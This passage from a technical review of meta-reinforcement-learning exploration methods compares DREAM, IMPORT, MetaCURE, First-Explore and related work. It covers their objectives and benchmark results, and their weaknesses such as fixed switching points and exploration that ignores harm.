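The exploitation policy $\pi^{\text{task}}(a \mid s, z)$ receives the state and this encoding, and learns from task reward in the ordinary way.

Left to itself, the encoder could store everything that distinguishes one kitchen from another, including the colour of the walls. An information bottleneck prevents this. Mutual information, written $I(z;\mu)$, measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about the task, and DREAM looks for the encoding with the least of it that still allows full reward:

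$$\min\; I(z;\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z \sim F_\psi(z\mid\mu)}\big[V^{\pi^{\text{task}}}(z;\mu)\big] = V^*(\mu) \;\text{ for all } \mu$$

$V^*(\mu)$ is the best return possible in task $\mu$. Since nobody knows $V^*$ in advance, the program maximises return minus a penalty instead:

$$\max_{\psi,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi^{\text{task}}}(z;\mu)\big] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu)$$

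In the code, the penalty becomes the squared length of $f_\psi(\mu)$, which pulls encodings together unless reward depends on keeping them apart.

The exploration policy then has to find out $z$. A decoder $q_\omega(z \mid \tau)$ estimates the encoding from what the agent has seen so far, and each step earns the improvement in that estimate:

$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \frac{q_\omega(z \mid \tau_{:t+1})}{q_\omega(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\right] - c$$

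The constant $c$ is a small charge for each step, 0.01 in most of the experiments. With the decoder in the same noisy form as the encoder, the reward reduces to a difference of squared distances:

$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \|f_\psi(\mu) - g_\omega(\tau_{:t})\|^2 - \|f_\psi(\mu) - g_\omega(\tau_{:t+1})\|^2 - c$$

where $g_\omega$ is the decoder's best estimate. If the estimate is a squared distance of 4 from the right encoding until the agent reads a map, and 0.2 afterwards, the step that reached the map earns 3.79. The earlier steps of the walk each cost 0.01. Credit for the discovery arrives when the agent makes it, with no episode boundary to cross and no dependence on whether the agent can use it yet.

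The exploration signal still depends partly on exploitation, because the encoder learns from exploitation reward. But exploitation no longer depends on exploration. Exploitation and the encoder can learn from the label first, which then gives exploration a stable target. In practice, though, the program trains all the parts together.

A new task has no useful label, so the agent runs its exploration policy for an episode, the decoder estimates $z$ from the record, and the exploitation policy acts on that estimate. To prepare the exploitation policy for this, training gives it the decoder's estimate in every other trial. Liu and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

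They also prove that the separate objectives don't rule out the best result. If the networks can represent the necessary functions, the agent can always get from any part of the environment to any other, and the exploration episode is long enough, then the optimum of DREAM's objectives satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\; \tau^{\text{exp}} \sim \pi^{\text{exp}}_\star,\; z \sim q_\star(z \mid \tau^{\text{exp}})}\big[V^{\pi^{\text{task}}_\star}(z;\mu)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[V^*(\mu)\big]$$

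At the optimum, the agent earns as much in the exploitation episodes as one that knew the task from the start. The guarantee does not cover how reliably training reaches that optimum. The proof also uses the constrained form of the bottleneck, but the program uses the penalty instead.

### Buses, fridges and a sign

Liu and colleagues argue that common benchmarks, such as running at an unknown speed, don't test exploration properly, because trying the possible solutions one by one is a good way to explore them. So they built four tests in which good exploration differs from exploitation.

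In the first two, the agent moves on a grid and has 20 steps to reach one of four corners. It loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 at the goal. Four coloured buses each lead close to a different corner, and their destinations vary between tasks. One version adds grey buses that never help, and the other adds a map showing where the coloured buses go. The goal changes each episode, so knowing where one bus goes isn't enough.

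In the cooking test, three fridges each hold one of four ingredients, and the agent has to put two ingredients in a pot in the right order. The last test uses camera images in a 3D room. A sign behind a barrier reads "blue", "red" or "green", and the agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up the object with that colour and the requested shape, and −1 for picking up any other.

The baselines include E-RL², VariBAD, and IMPORT, which uses the task ID without separating the objectives. For PEARL, Liu and colleagues calculated the return of perfect Thompson sampling, which is the most any trained version could earn by that method. They trained each of the other methods with three random seeds. Each test used 100 trials, and each trial had one exploration episode and one exploitation episode.

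| Test | DREAM | E-RL² | IMPORT | VariBAD | PEARL upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting buses | optimal within 1 million steps | same as no exploration | same as no exploration | same as no exploration, after about 3 million steps | below optimal |
| Map | optimal, a return of 0.8 | same as no exploration | same as no exploration | same as no exploration, after about 3 million steps | below optimal |
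| Cooking | near-optimal | 3.8 times lower than DREAM | below E-RL² | learned slowly | below optimal |
| 3D sign | read the sign and solved the task | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | below optimal |

DREAM's agent rode three of the four coloured buses and inferred where the fourth must go. In the map version, apart from one unnecessary bus ride, it went to the map and then ended the episode. The agents trained end to end mostly ignored buses and maps and walked to the goal. In the 3D room they avoided all the objects, because touching one without having read the sign risks losing a point.

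Removing the bottleneck hurt performance on the test with irrelevant grey buses, because the agent explored those buses too and ran out of time for the coloured ones. On the other three tests, removing it made little difference. A plot of the learned encodings supports the view that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information. The tasks with grey buses fell into 24 clusters, one for each arrangement of the coloured buses, and tasks in the same cluster differed only in where the grey buses went.

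The results fit the circular dependence well, with three qualifications. First, Liu and colleagues designed the tests to expose this weakness, so the size of the advantage doesn't carry over to other tasks. Second, the generalisation test in cooking held out only one of 64 kitchens. Third, their version of VariBAD differs from the original in that it uses Q-learning, leaves out a penalty term and fixes the variance at a tiny value, so its policy gets no measure of how uncertain the belief is. They report that learning the variance didn't help in their tests, but the result is still weaker evidence about the original method than the shared name suggests.

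### IMPORT: the same label, without the reward for finding out

DREAM's advantage could come simply from having the task ID, which E-RL² and VariBAD don't get. IMPORT makes it possible to check this. Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, train two policies that share most of their network. One receives an encoding $f_\mu(\mu)$ of the task's label or description, and the other an encoding $f_H(\tau)$ of the agent's history. The objective is

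$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid \pi_H\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid \pi_\mu\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big\|f_\mu(\mu) - f_H(\tau_{:t})\big\|^2\Big]$$

The policy that knows the task learns quickly. The last term then pulls the encoding of the history towards the encoding of the task, so that the history-based policy can reuse what the first policy has learned.

That last term contains nearly the same squared distance as DREAM's exploration reward, but IMPORT uses it only to adjust how the network reads its history, and ignores the effect on which history the agent collects. DREAM rewards the exploration policy for actions that make the task easier to identify, while IMPORT gives no extra reward for them.

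Liu and colleagues report that in the cooking test, IMPORT's agent solved the task when it had the ID and failed without it. The agent had therefore learned to cook, but it still didn't look in the fridges. This suggests that learning to exploit with the ID isn't enough for an agent to learn to explore, and that it must also be able to get the same information from its own observations.

Kamienny and colleagues had better results with IMPORT in their own maze, which was the model for the 3D test. A sign shows which of two goals is correct, and the best route takes 19 steps. IMPORT learned this faster than an ordinary recurrent policy and than the method of Humplik and colleagues, which predicts the task description. The published learning curves come from a version in which the sign stands between the start and the goals, so an agent that heads for the goals is likely to come across it. In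 the version by Liu and colleagues, the agent must walk around a barrier before it can get any reward. Exploration and exploitation should block each other's learning much less when the agent finds the information on its way to the goals.

IMPORT also works in settings that DREAM doesn't address. On a bandit with 20 arms whose probabilities changed about five times per episode, it earned 42.3 over 100 pulls, compared with 30.5 for the recurrent policy. Because the task can change at any moment, the agent must be able to start exploring again. Kamienny and colleagues criticise methods that first identify the task and then exploit because it is hard to decide when to switch, and because such methods waste time on facts that don't affect reward. DREAM's bottleneck addresses the second problem, but DREAM still switches from exploration to exploitation at a fixed point.

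### What DREAM takes for granted

Labels are easy to provide when the training tasks form a fixed list. Liu and colleagues give as examples numbered kitchens in a robot factory and user names in a recommendation system. The labels also don't have to be perfect. The agent still reached the optimal return of 0.8 when each map task had three different labels, assigned at random.

But DREAM needs tasks to recur, because the encoder learns what "kitchen 17" requires only if the exploitation policy trains there repeatedly. If a program generates a new task for every trial, as it could in AdA's vast task space, no label appears twice and the encoder can't learn what any label requires. A description of the task, such as the position of the goal, could replace the label if tasks with similar descriptions need similar behaviour. The exploitation policy must also find reward by ordinary means once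 it knows the label. If reward is too rare for that, separating the objectives does not remove the original difficulty.

DREAM also gives its exploration policy no task reward, so the policy is not trained to avoid breaking plates on the way to the fridge. Like an E-RL² agent, it would search in the two-episode task with the hidden source, even though staying earns more. The per-step penalty $c$ shortens exploration, but it does not depend on how much reward the agent gives up or how much damage it does.

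### When there isn't time to find out everything

The consistency proof requires an exploration episode long enough to recover all of $z$. In a shorter episode, the agent has to choose what to find out, and DREAM's objective trains it to maximize the amount of information it gathers rather than how much that information increases reward.

An invented task shows the difference. The agent has to choose one of four doors and set a lever to the left or right. All eight combinations of correct door and correct lever setting are equally likely. The correct door gives a reward of 0.1 and the correct lever setting gives a reward of 1, while penalties for wrong choices make the average reward for guessing zero. In the exploration episode, the agent has time to read only one of two notes.

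| Note | Information gained about $z$ | Return in the exploitation episode |
|---|---|---|
| Names the door | 2 bits | 0.1 |
| Gives the lever setting | 1 bit | 1 |

The full reward is 1.1, so the constraint forces the encoding to contain both facts. The exploration objective then favours the door, even though it is worth only a tenth as much as the lever. An end-to-end method with masked early reward would compare 0.1 with 1 and favour the lever, provided the agent had learned to use both notes.

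The penalty form can avoid the mistake. With information measured in nats, the penalty is about $1.39\lambda$ for encoding the door and $0.69\lambda$ for encoding the lever. At $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a gain of 0.1 doesn't justify the penalty for the door, so the encoder drops nearly all of that information and the agent reads the note about the lever. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the encoder keeps both facts and the problem returns. It also returns at $\lambda = 1$ if the reward is 3 for the door and 4 for the lever, since both facts are then worth keeping, so no single value of $\lambda$ works for every scale of reward.

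Liu and colleagues' code might do better than the formula here. Its exploration reward measures distances between encodings, and encodings could end up further apart when they differ in facts that matter more to reward. They report near-optimal returns for $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 1, but not for 3, on tests where the agent had time to learn everything relevant. The agent never had to choose between learning a large, unimportant fact and a small, important one.

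An obvious fix is to value each fact by the reward it makes possible. That puts the exploitation return back into the exploration signal, so early in training, exploration and exploitation would again block each other's learning. Later they might not, because by then the exploitation policy has learned from the labels how to use each fact. Training with DREAM's reward first and then switching to the exploitation return could combine the strengths of both, but Liu and colleagues don't try it.

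### MetaCURE: information about the whole task

*MetaCURE* also trains separate exploration and exploitation policies, but its exploration policy seeks information about the task's identity itself, with no bottleneck to remove what is irrelevant to reward. Two networks predict the next state and reward. One knows which task it is in, and the other has only the agent's experience so far. The exploration reward is the difference between their errors, plus a share of the task reward:

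$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = L_{\text{pred}}(\text{from experience}) - L_{\text{pred}}(\text{from task ID}) + \lambda r_t$$

An observation contains information about the task if knowing the task would have made the observation easier to predict. Pure noise is equally unpredictable to the network that is given the task and the one that isn't, so it produces no exploration reward. In one test, a region of the plane gave random readings. Late in training, the network given the task still had an average error of 1.312 there, but the exploration reward without the task-reward share averaged −0.006, so the agent had no incentive to stay.

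The grey buses' destinations, however, are a fixed part of the task rather than noise, so the network that is given the task can predict them. A first ride on a grey bus narrows four possible destinations to one, which yields two bits of information, as much as a first ride on a coloured bus. MetaCURE's information term would therefore reward both equally. Nobody seems to have run MetaCURE on the bus test, but DREAM without its bottleneck had the same incentive and wasted its exploration. MetaCURE's exploration reward also includes some task reward, which might steer it away from some useless facts, but only when the useful ones lie near reward.

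MetaCURE's reward has the advantage of working before the agent has earned any task reward. DREAM's encoder has to learn from task reward which facts are relevant, whereas MetaCURE's networks can learn from any transition. In the noise test, the error of the network that is given the task levelled off after 0.5 million samples, compared with 1.5 million for the network that isn't. Early in training, the reward is therefore close to the second network's error alone, and it drives the agent towards whatever that network can't yet predict. This helps the agent find rare rewards during meta-training. The exploitation policy then learns from the same stored experience.

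*MetaCURE* reports results on six simulated control tasks, with six seeds and sparse reward in both training and testing. It clearly outperformed the baselines, which included RL², E-RL², VariBAD and PEARL. On a two-legged walker with an unknown target speed, it tried the possible speeds in the first episode and held the right one in the second. It also had the highest success rate on two robot-arm tasks, where PEARL was the only baseline to succeed at all. Performance collapsed without the information reward. A version without a separate exploitation policy also did much worse, but it trained its belief about the task differently, so the separation may not explain the whole drop.

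### Later work on separate exploration

*A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* (2025) uses the idea of identifying the task first in its simplest form, with a known, finite set of tasks. Its algorithm repeatedly picks the test that is sure to rule out the most remaining tasks, gathers samples and drops every task that fits them much worse than the best one does. When only one task is left, it plays the best policy for that task. The algorithm provably identifies the right task with high probability. Like MetaCURE, though, it may use pulls to tell apart two tasks that have the same best action.

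Work on language models has borrowed the separation more loosely. *Step-wise Policy for Rare-tool Knowledge (SPaRK)* (2025) cites DREAM's separate objectives as a model for training a language model to choose among tools, and rewards both varied tool use and good answers. Rarely used tools aren't necessarily informative, so its variety reward is closer to a novelty bonus than to DREAM's reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) keeps a single objective for a model that searches for information over several episodes. By default it counts reward from every episode, with an option to mask exploration episodes as E-RL² does. Exploration in this method still depends on how well the model exploits what it found.

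Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, get both behaviours from one policy and need no task labels. Their method, MetaBFM, builds on behaviour foundation models, which learn without reward to pursue many possible objectives. A list of numbers $z$ again tells the policy what to pursue, but here the agent infers it from the rewards it has seen. The policy learns to maximise

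$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{SF}} + \alpha\, Q_R$$

where $Q_{\text{SF}}$ is the value of pursuing the inferred objective. In exploration mode, $Q_R$ is the value of visiting states that are new within the trial and of seeing transitions that the agent's model of the environment predicted badly. The user sets $\alpha$ to 1 for exploration and to 0 for exploitation.

In a small grid with sparse rewards, exploring with a high $\alpha$ and then lowering it over six episodes earned more reward than exploiting throughout. On a benchmark of 45 robot-arm tasks, the arm kept reaching new parts of the table from one episode to the next in exploration mode, but mostly repeated its first attempt in reward-following mode. MetaBFM failed on the benchmark's five held-out manipulation tasks. Grigsby and colleagues avoid the circular dependence much as DREAM does, because the exploration reward doesn't depend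 on success in exploitation. But novelty is a poor guide to relevance, since a ride on a grey bus is as new as a ride on any other bus. The user also has to decide when to lower $\alpha$, so the method still has the problem of the fixed switch.

A way to test the diagnosis itself comes from *LatentGym* (2026), a set of environments for measuring how agents learn across related tasks. One agent, A, plays the first $K$ tasks of a sequence. Another, B, inherits the complete history and plays the rest:

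$$R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B) = \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} r_i$$

Changing A while holding B fixed measures exploration, and changing B while holding A fixed measures exploitation. Researchers could do the same with the episodes within a trial. If the circular dependence explains E-RL²'s failure on the map test, then early in training its agent should gain little from an exploration record that includes the map, while a competent exploiter should gain a lot from the same record. Most of the evidence for DREAM outside the bandit consists of returns from complete trials, which can't separate exploration from exploitation.

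## The view that early rewards punish exploration: First-Explore

In DREAM's bandit, an agent that can't yet exploit neither gains nor loses reward by exploring. But in many other tasks, exploring means giving up immediate reward. Norman and Clune argue in their First-Explore paper (2023, revised November 2024) that under the cumulative-reward objective, this loss makes the outer loop teach the untrained agent to avoid exploring. The avoidance lasts because an agent that never explores can't learn to exploit what exploring would reveal.

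The failure occurs only when the best policy has to give up immediate reward to explore, and when exploring is worthwhile only if the agent then exploits reliably.

### How an untrained agent learns not to explore

A small bandit problem shows the effect. The agent gets ten pulls per trial. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm 2 gives the same reward on every pull within a task, which is 2 in a quarter of the tasks and −2/3 in the rest, so its average over tasks is zero. An agent that always pulls arm 1 gets a total reward of 5 per trial.

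Suppose the agent instead probes arm 2 once, on the first pull. On each of the nine later pulls it uses what it learned with probability $r$, and otherwise picks an arm at random. When it uses its knowledge, it earns 2 in a quarter of the tasks and 0.5 in the rest, which averages 0.875. A random pick earns 0.25 on average. The expected total is

$$0 + 9\,\big[\,0.875\,r + 0.25\,(1-r)\,\big] = 2.25 + 5.625\,r$$

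A perfectly reliable agent earns 7.875, so the best policy explores. But exploring earns more than 5 only if $r$ is above about 0.49. A new network has an $r$ near zero and earns about 2.25 after a probe. The outer loop therefore makes the agent probe less often, which gives it fewer chances to learn what to do after a probe. The three-episode version of the hidden-source task had a similar threshold, at three-quarters.

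The threshold also depends on what the agent does when it fails to use its knowledge. If it falls back on arm 1 instead of picking at random, its expected total is $4.5 + 3.375\,r$, and exploring is worthwhile once $r$ is above 0.15. An agent that has settled on arm 1 would therefore need much less skill to benefit from exploring, but by then it rarely explores.

Success then depends on what the outer loop learns first. Preferring arm 1 takes no memory, and every pull provides evidence for it. Using a probe takes memory and a different response to each result, and only trials with a probe can teach it. (With two arms, a random agent tries arm 2 so often that training might still succeed. With more arms and noisy rewards, it has much less time.)

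Earlier work had recognised part of this failure, though Norman and Clune call it previously unrecognised. Stadie and colleagues had seen RL² agents settle for an easy reward, and they masked early rewards to encourage exploration. Liu and colleagues also noted that the training signal can discourage good exploration. Norman and Clune add an emphasis on reliability and experiments that vary whether exploring requires giving up reward.

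### Two policies trained by imitation

First-Explore trains an exploration policy and an exploitation policy, which share one transformer and differ only in its last layer. During training they take turns on the same task:

1. The exploration policy plays an episode, with its own earlier episodes from this trial in context.
2. The exploitation policy receives all of these exploration episodes and plays one episode.
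3. The program compares the return of that exploitation episode with the best one so far in the trial, starting from a preset baseline.
4. If the return equals or beats the best so far, the exploitation episode counts as "maximal". If it beats the best so far, the exploration episode just before it also counts as "informative".
5. The program drops the exploitation episode from the context, and the exploration policy plays again.

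A copy of the network learns to imitate only the actions in maximal and informative episodes. The copy periodically replaces the network that plays, after every update in the bandit experiments and after every 10,000 updates in the grid experiments. Replacing it less often keeps the agent's behaviour varied for longer, but slows learning.

An invented trial with a baseline of 0 shows which episodes the copy imitates:

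| Pair of episodes | Exploitation return | Best return before | Exploration episode | Exploitation episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ignored | imitated |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | imitated | imitated |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | ignored | ignored |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | imitated | imitated |

The table omits the reward from exploration episodes because that reward doesn't affect the labels. An exploration episode that lost 10 points counts as informative if the next exploitation episode sets a record. An agent that exploits badly may produce few informative episodes, but the outer loop doesn't train it to avoid exploring.

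Unlike E-RL², First-Explore evaluates each exploration episode separately, based on the exploitation episode immediately after it, so it can credit a useful second episode without crediting a useless third. Within an episode, however, it trains the policy to imitate every action equally.

Comparing single returns also makes the labels sensitive to luck. Norman and Clune acknowledge this but hold that the labels are correct on average. That seems too optimistic when rewards vary from pull to pull. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 3 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.75. Once a pull has set a record of 3, only another 3 can match it, so for the rest of the trial the copy imitates only pulls of the second arm, although the first has the higher average. The problem doesn't arise in the two navigation domains, where rewards stay fixed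 within a task. Norman and Clune also expect the two-policy framework to work with ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms, which would average over such luck.

### Choosing when to switch

After training, the program chooses how long to explore. It tests different values of $k$ on new tasks, exploring for $k$ episodes and exploiting for the remaining $n-k$, and keeps the value with the highest average total reward. The weights stay fixed, so this takes little computation compared with training. In the bandit experiments, separate training runs selected different values of $k$, depending on how good their exploration and exploitation policies were.

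E-RL² needs this number before training, and Grigsby and colleagues leave MetaBFM's schedule to the user. First-Explore picks $k$ by measured reward.

This step reintroduces the cumulative-reward objective once it can no longer interfere with learning. It can shorten exploration that is too long, but it may not be able to skip exploration that isn't worthwhile at all. The exploitation policy trains only on contexts with at least one exploration episode, so it has no training for $k=0$. First-Explore might therefore still search in the two-episode version of the hidden-source task, even though staying earns 12 and searching earns 10.

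### Results with and without a cost of exploring

Norman and Clune tested the method in three domains. For two of them, they also made a version in which exploring doesn't require giving up reward. The figures are mean total rewards per trial over five training runs.

| Domain | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, exploring costs reward | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
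| Bandit, exploring costs nothing | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Dark Treasure Rooms, exploring costs reward | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms, exploring costs nothing | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze, exploring costs reward | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The bandit has ten arms and 100 pulls. Nine arms have unknown average rewards, drawn from a bell curve around zero, and each pull adds noise. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5 in the version where exploring means giving up early reward, and always gives 0 in the other. An agent that knew all the averages would get a total reward of about 149 in the 0.5 version.

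Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the first arm, which gives exactly 50. The fifth must have scored about 80, given the mean of 56.1. This is the clearest result in the paper because the two versions differ only in the reward from one arm. The agent is free to ignore that arm, yet raising its reward cut RL²'s total by more than half.

First-Explore sampled arms for about ten pulls and then switched sharply to good ones. It beat Thompson sampling (123.3) and UCB (116.8), a standard method that favours arms whose value is still uncertain. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of this domain because they couldn't get either to work well, even in the version where exploring doesn't mean giving up reward.

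Dark Treasure Rooms are grids of 9 by 9 squares with eight hidden objects. The agent sees only its own coordinates and has nine steps per episode, over ten episodes. In the costly version, the objects are worth between −4 and 2, with all values equally likely. A third of them are treasures worth 1 on average, and an object of unknown value is worth −1 on average. If the agent visits a new object and then returns to it $n$ times only if it is a treasure, the expected gain is

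$$-1 + \frac{n}{3}$$

The first visit is therefore worthwhile only if the agent would make more than three successful return visits. It has nine chances to return after the first episode, so it must succeed in more than a third of them. RL² and VariBAD instead learned to stay almost still.

Norman and Clune also tried milder traps. With a worst value of −2.83, a first visit yields a net gain after just over one return, so exploiting one time in nine is nearly enough. RL² still scored only 0.4, against 4.4 for First-Explore. The height of the threshold seems to matter less here than whether the immediate reward is negative. The bandit results also suggest this. By a rough calculation, an agent that otherwise stayed with the first arm would gain from a single early probe if it used the result on just 5% of its later pulls. Four of the RL² runs never reached even that level, which suggests that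 they stopped probing very early.

In Ray Maze, the agent navigates a random maze by measuring distances in 15 directions. It can see three goals but can't tell which are good. Each has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, and only the first goal reached in an episode counts. The trial has four episodes. Visiting a goal in the first episode loses 0.4 on average and can gain an average of 0.3 in each of the other three, so it increases total reward only if the agent exploits successfully more than 44% of the time. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot in all five runs. Ray Maze has no version without the penalty, so the results don't separate the penalty's effect from the general difficulty of the maze.

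### Would more training help?

Norman and Clune claim that the other methods fail however long they train. Their evidence comes from the treasure rooms, where RL² and VariBAD learned almost immediately to stand still and kept doing so. HyperX's reward rose slowly towards zero, but only because its novelty bonus was fading and the agent moved less and less. When Norman and Clune made HyperX's training ten times longer or ten times shorter, the same thing happened over the new period. This is a useful test of whether a temporary bonus can get an agent past the difficulty. HyperX moved around while the bonus lasted, mostly over squares it had already visited, but it didn't learn to go back for treasure.

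The claim has less support elsewhere. In the bandit, Norman and Clune extended RL²'s training to 40 hours because it was still improving after 10. In Ray Maze, they trained First-Explore for 75 hours and the other methods for only 10, arguing that the others had already converged.

### What the comparison leaves open

Besides having two policies, First-Explore differs from RL² in using a transformer and learning by imitation. It did better than RL² even where exploring carried no penalty, so part of its advantage must come from something other than the separate policies. A single policy with the same network and imitation rule, judged by total reward, would show how much the separation contributes, but the paper doesn't include one. But the network and the learning rule can't explain why RL² does so much worse when exploring is penalized, since RL² is the same method in both versions of the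 task.

The main comparisons also omit E-RL² and DREAM, which Norman and Clune discuss only in an appendix. They explain that both methods use the final-episode objective. Omitting E-RL² is a serious gap because E-RL² removes the same penalty, and one could train it with different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the best by total reward, as First-Explore does with $k$. Norman and Clune object that E-RL² has trouble identifying which exploration episode helped, and that a number fixed in advance suits neither hard tasks nor training that moves from easy tasks to difficult ones. Both objections are reasonable, but only an experiment could show how much they matter in these domains.

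Omitting DREAM is easier to defend, because DREAM needs tasks that recur, and treasure rooms almost never do. In its appendix, First-Explore also criticises DREAM's four interacting components, but concedes that DREAM learns from fewer samples because it avoids learning to explore and to exploit at the same time.

First-Explore doesn't avoid that problem. If the exploitation policy can't read a map, an exploration episode that finds the map is no more likely to count as informative than any other. First-Explore can identify better exploration only after the exploitation policy has learned something from random exploration. That works in a treasure room, where a random walk sometimes hits a treasure, but may work poorly in DREAM's bus tests. Norman and Clune suggest starting with easy tasks and making them harder, but they don't test this in the paper.

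### Is the objective at fault, or the data?

The best policy under the cumulative-reward objective explores in all of these domains, so the objective doesn't rule out success. The failure comes from training, where an RL² agent learns from trials it generates itself and its returns reflect its current, unreliable exploitation.

Norman and Clune's diagnosis is compatible with Rentschler and Roberts's success with a reward-only objective, because Rentschler and Roberts used random data and Q-learning, which avoided both problems. Their test tasks also had no safe option that gave more reward at first than exploring. Training their agent on the bandit with the fixed arm would test the diagnosis directly. If the agent learned to explore there, the problem would be how RL² gathers data and estimates returns, and separate policies would be one of several remedies.

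Agents can also explore too much early in training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes an agent that at first tried too many arms and gradually learned to try fewer, in a bandit with ten pulls per trial and two arms, one giving a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. No arm in that bandit is a safe choice from the start, and a random agent switches arms constantly, so the outer loop had excess exploration to remove. An added reward that favoured the first winning arm sped this up when its form left the best policy unchanged. When the same reward was given directly for each pull, the agent stuck to the first winning arm even if it was the bad one. An added reward that favoured exploring might help RL² in the treasure rooms, though the bandit experiment doesn't test that.

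Two papers on language-model agents report related problems. *Learning to Explore* (2026) compares two ways of scoring exploratory actions and finds slightly less exploration when actions are scored by letting the current agent continue from them. The suggested reason, which resembles the reliability threshold, is that the current agent may not yet be able to turn the information into reward. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents trained only on task reward gained little from a separate exploration phase and sometimes did worse with one. Alternating between task reward and a reward for exploring during training helped.

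*Clearing the Fog* (2026) describes an "exploration collapse" in which trained agents got better at choosing among the items in view but didn't look further. But exploratory actions made up only 0.10% of the expert examples the agents first learned from, so the agents may never have had a habit of exploring for training to remove. None of the three varied how much reward agents lose by exploring while holding the rest of the task fixed, as Norman and Clune did, so their results are consistent with the diagnosis but don't confirm it.

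### One episode ahead, and one switch for every task

First-Explore values an exploration episode only by the exploitation episode right after it. Norman and Clune illustrate the weakness with someone who explores a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. On the first day, walking in a spiral and searching one quadrant both cover as much new ground as possible, so the two plans are equally good judged by that day alone. But after the spiral, the explorer has to cross familiar ground every morning, while someone who works by quadrants can take a fresh one each day.

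Information that is useful only in combination is harder for First-Explore to credit. Suppose two notes each hold half the code to a safe, and the agent can read one per episode. Reading the first note doesn't raise the next exploitation return, so it never counts as informative. A reward for information, like DREAM's, would credit both halves. Norman and Clune propose crediting each exploration episode with a weighted sum of all later exploitation returns. This would fix the problem in principle, but it would bring back the noise of long returns and the need to choose a discount.

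The fixed switching point lowers First-Explore's reward, and Ray Maze lets us estimate by how much. The best policy visits one goal in the first episode and tries a second only if the first was bad, which earns 0.64. An agent that always explores for one episode loses 0.4 and then gains 0.3 three times, for a total of 0.5. An agent that always visits a new goal in each of the first two episodes earns only 0.22. First-Explore scores 0.47, close to the best possible with one exploration episode, so most of its shortfall could come from the fixed switch rather than from poor navigation. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to decide when the agent has enough information.

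### Exploration that ignores harm

First-Explore's exploration policy ignores negative rewards, whether they mean that the agent missed an opportunity or that it broke something. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries a new recipe in someone's home and makes mistakes that damage the kitchen or endanger people. Penalising those mistakes would have almost no effect on how it explores. The same is true of E-RL² and DREAM. Choosing $k$ by total reward helps only a little, because it can shorten dangerous exploration but can't make the agent explore more carefully.

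This hardly matters in a simulator. For a physical robot, Norman and Clune propose adding a safety penalty to the exploration policy's training. They suggest that the robot could even be safer than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, since it would already tend to avoid dangerous actions when it entered a new home. But the penalty has to exclude the ordinary losses of reward that come with exploring. In the treasure rooms, a penalty for stepping on traps would probably train the exploration policy to stand still, as training on ordinary reward did with RL².

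A constraint separates the two kinds of loss more cleanly than a penalty does. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) requires every policy the agent uses on a new task, including the first, to satisfy the task's safety constraints. Within those constraints, the agent may give up any amount of reward while it learns.

In a new task, however, the agent may not know what is dangerous, and it can't safely find out by trying. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) therefore defines safety over both the agent's physical state and its belief about the task. The agent learns to estimate the probability that it will stay out of unsafe regions indefinitely, and uses this estimate to filter its actions and constrain its training. A robot that isn't sure whether a stove is hot could keep away until it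 has better evidence. An exploration policy restricted by such a filter would still need a signal like First-Explore's to learn which permitted actions are informative.

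## Does credit from later episodes make language-model agents explore?

The agents that failed to explore in the tests of DREAM and First-Explore all began as untrained networks, so they had to learn to use information before they could earn more reward by finding it. A language model can already follow instructions and read the text that serves as its memory of earlier episodes. If weak exploitation stops the outer loop from reinforcing exploration, credit from later episodes should work much better on a language model.

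Jiang and colleagues tried this in December 2025 with LaMer, which trains Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. A trial has up to three episodes, with a written reflection after each failure, and the default cross-episode discount is 0.6. The outer loop also trains the reflections, using the reward from the next episode. The tests included MineSweeper; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description.

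The strongest ordinary method was GiGPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with others at the same task instead of using a learned baseline. GiGPO and LaMer both used 24 episodes per task for each update. GiGPO ran them separately, while LaMer grouped them into eight trials of three episodes. LaMer took about twice as long because the episodes in a trial have to run in order. The table gives success rates in percent.

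| Test | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

LaMer's advantage comes almost entirely from second and third attempts. The reported rates imply that after a failed first attempt, LaMer's second attempt succeeded 17% of the time in Sokoban, 40% in MineSweeper and 52% in Webshop. GiGPO's second attempt succeeded between 3% and 6% of the time.

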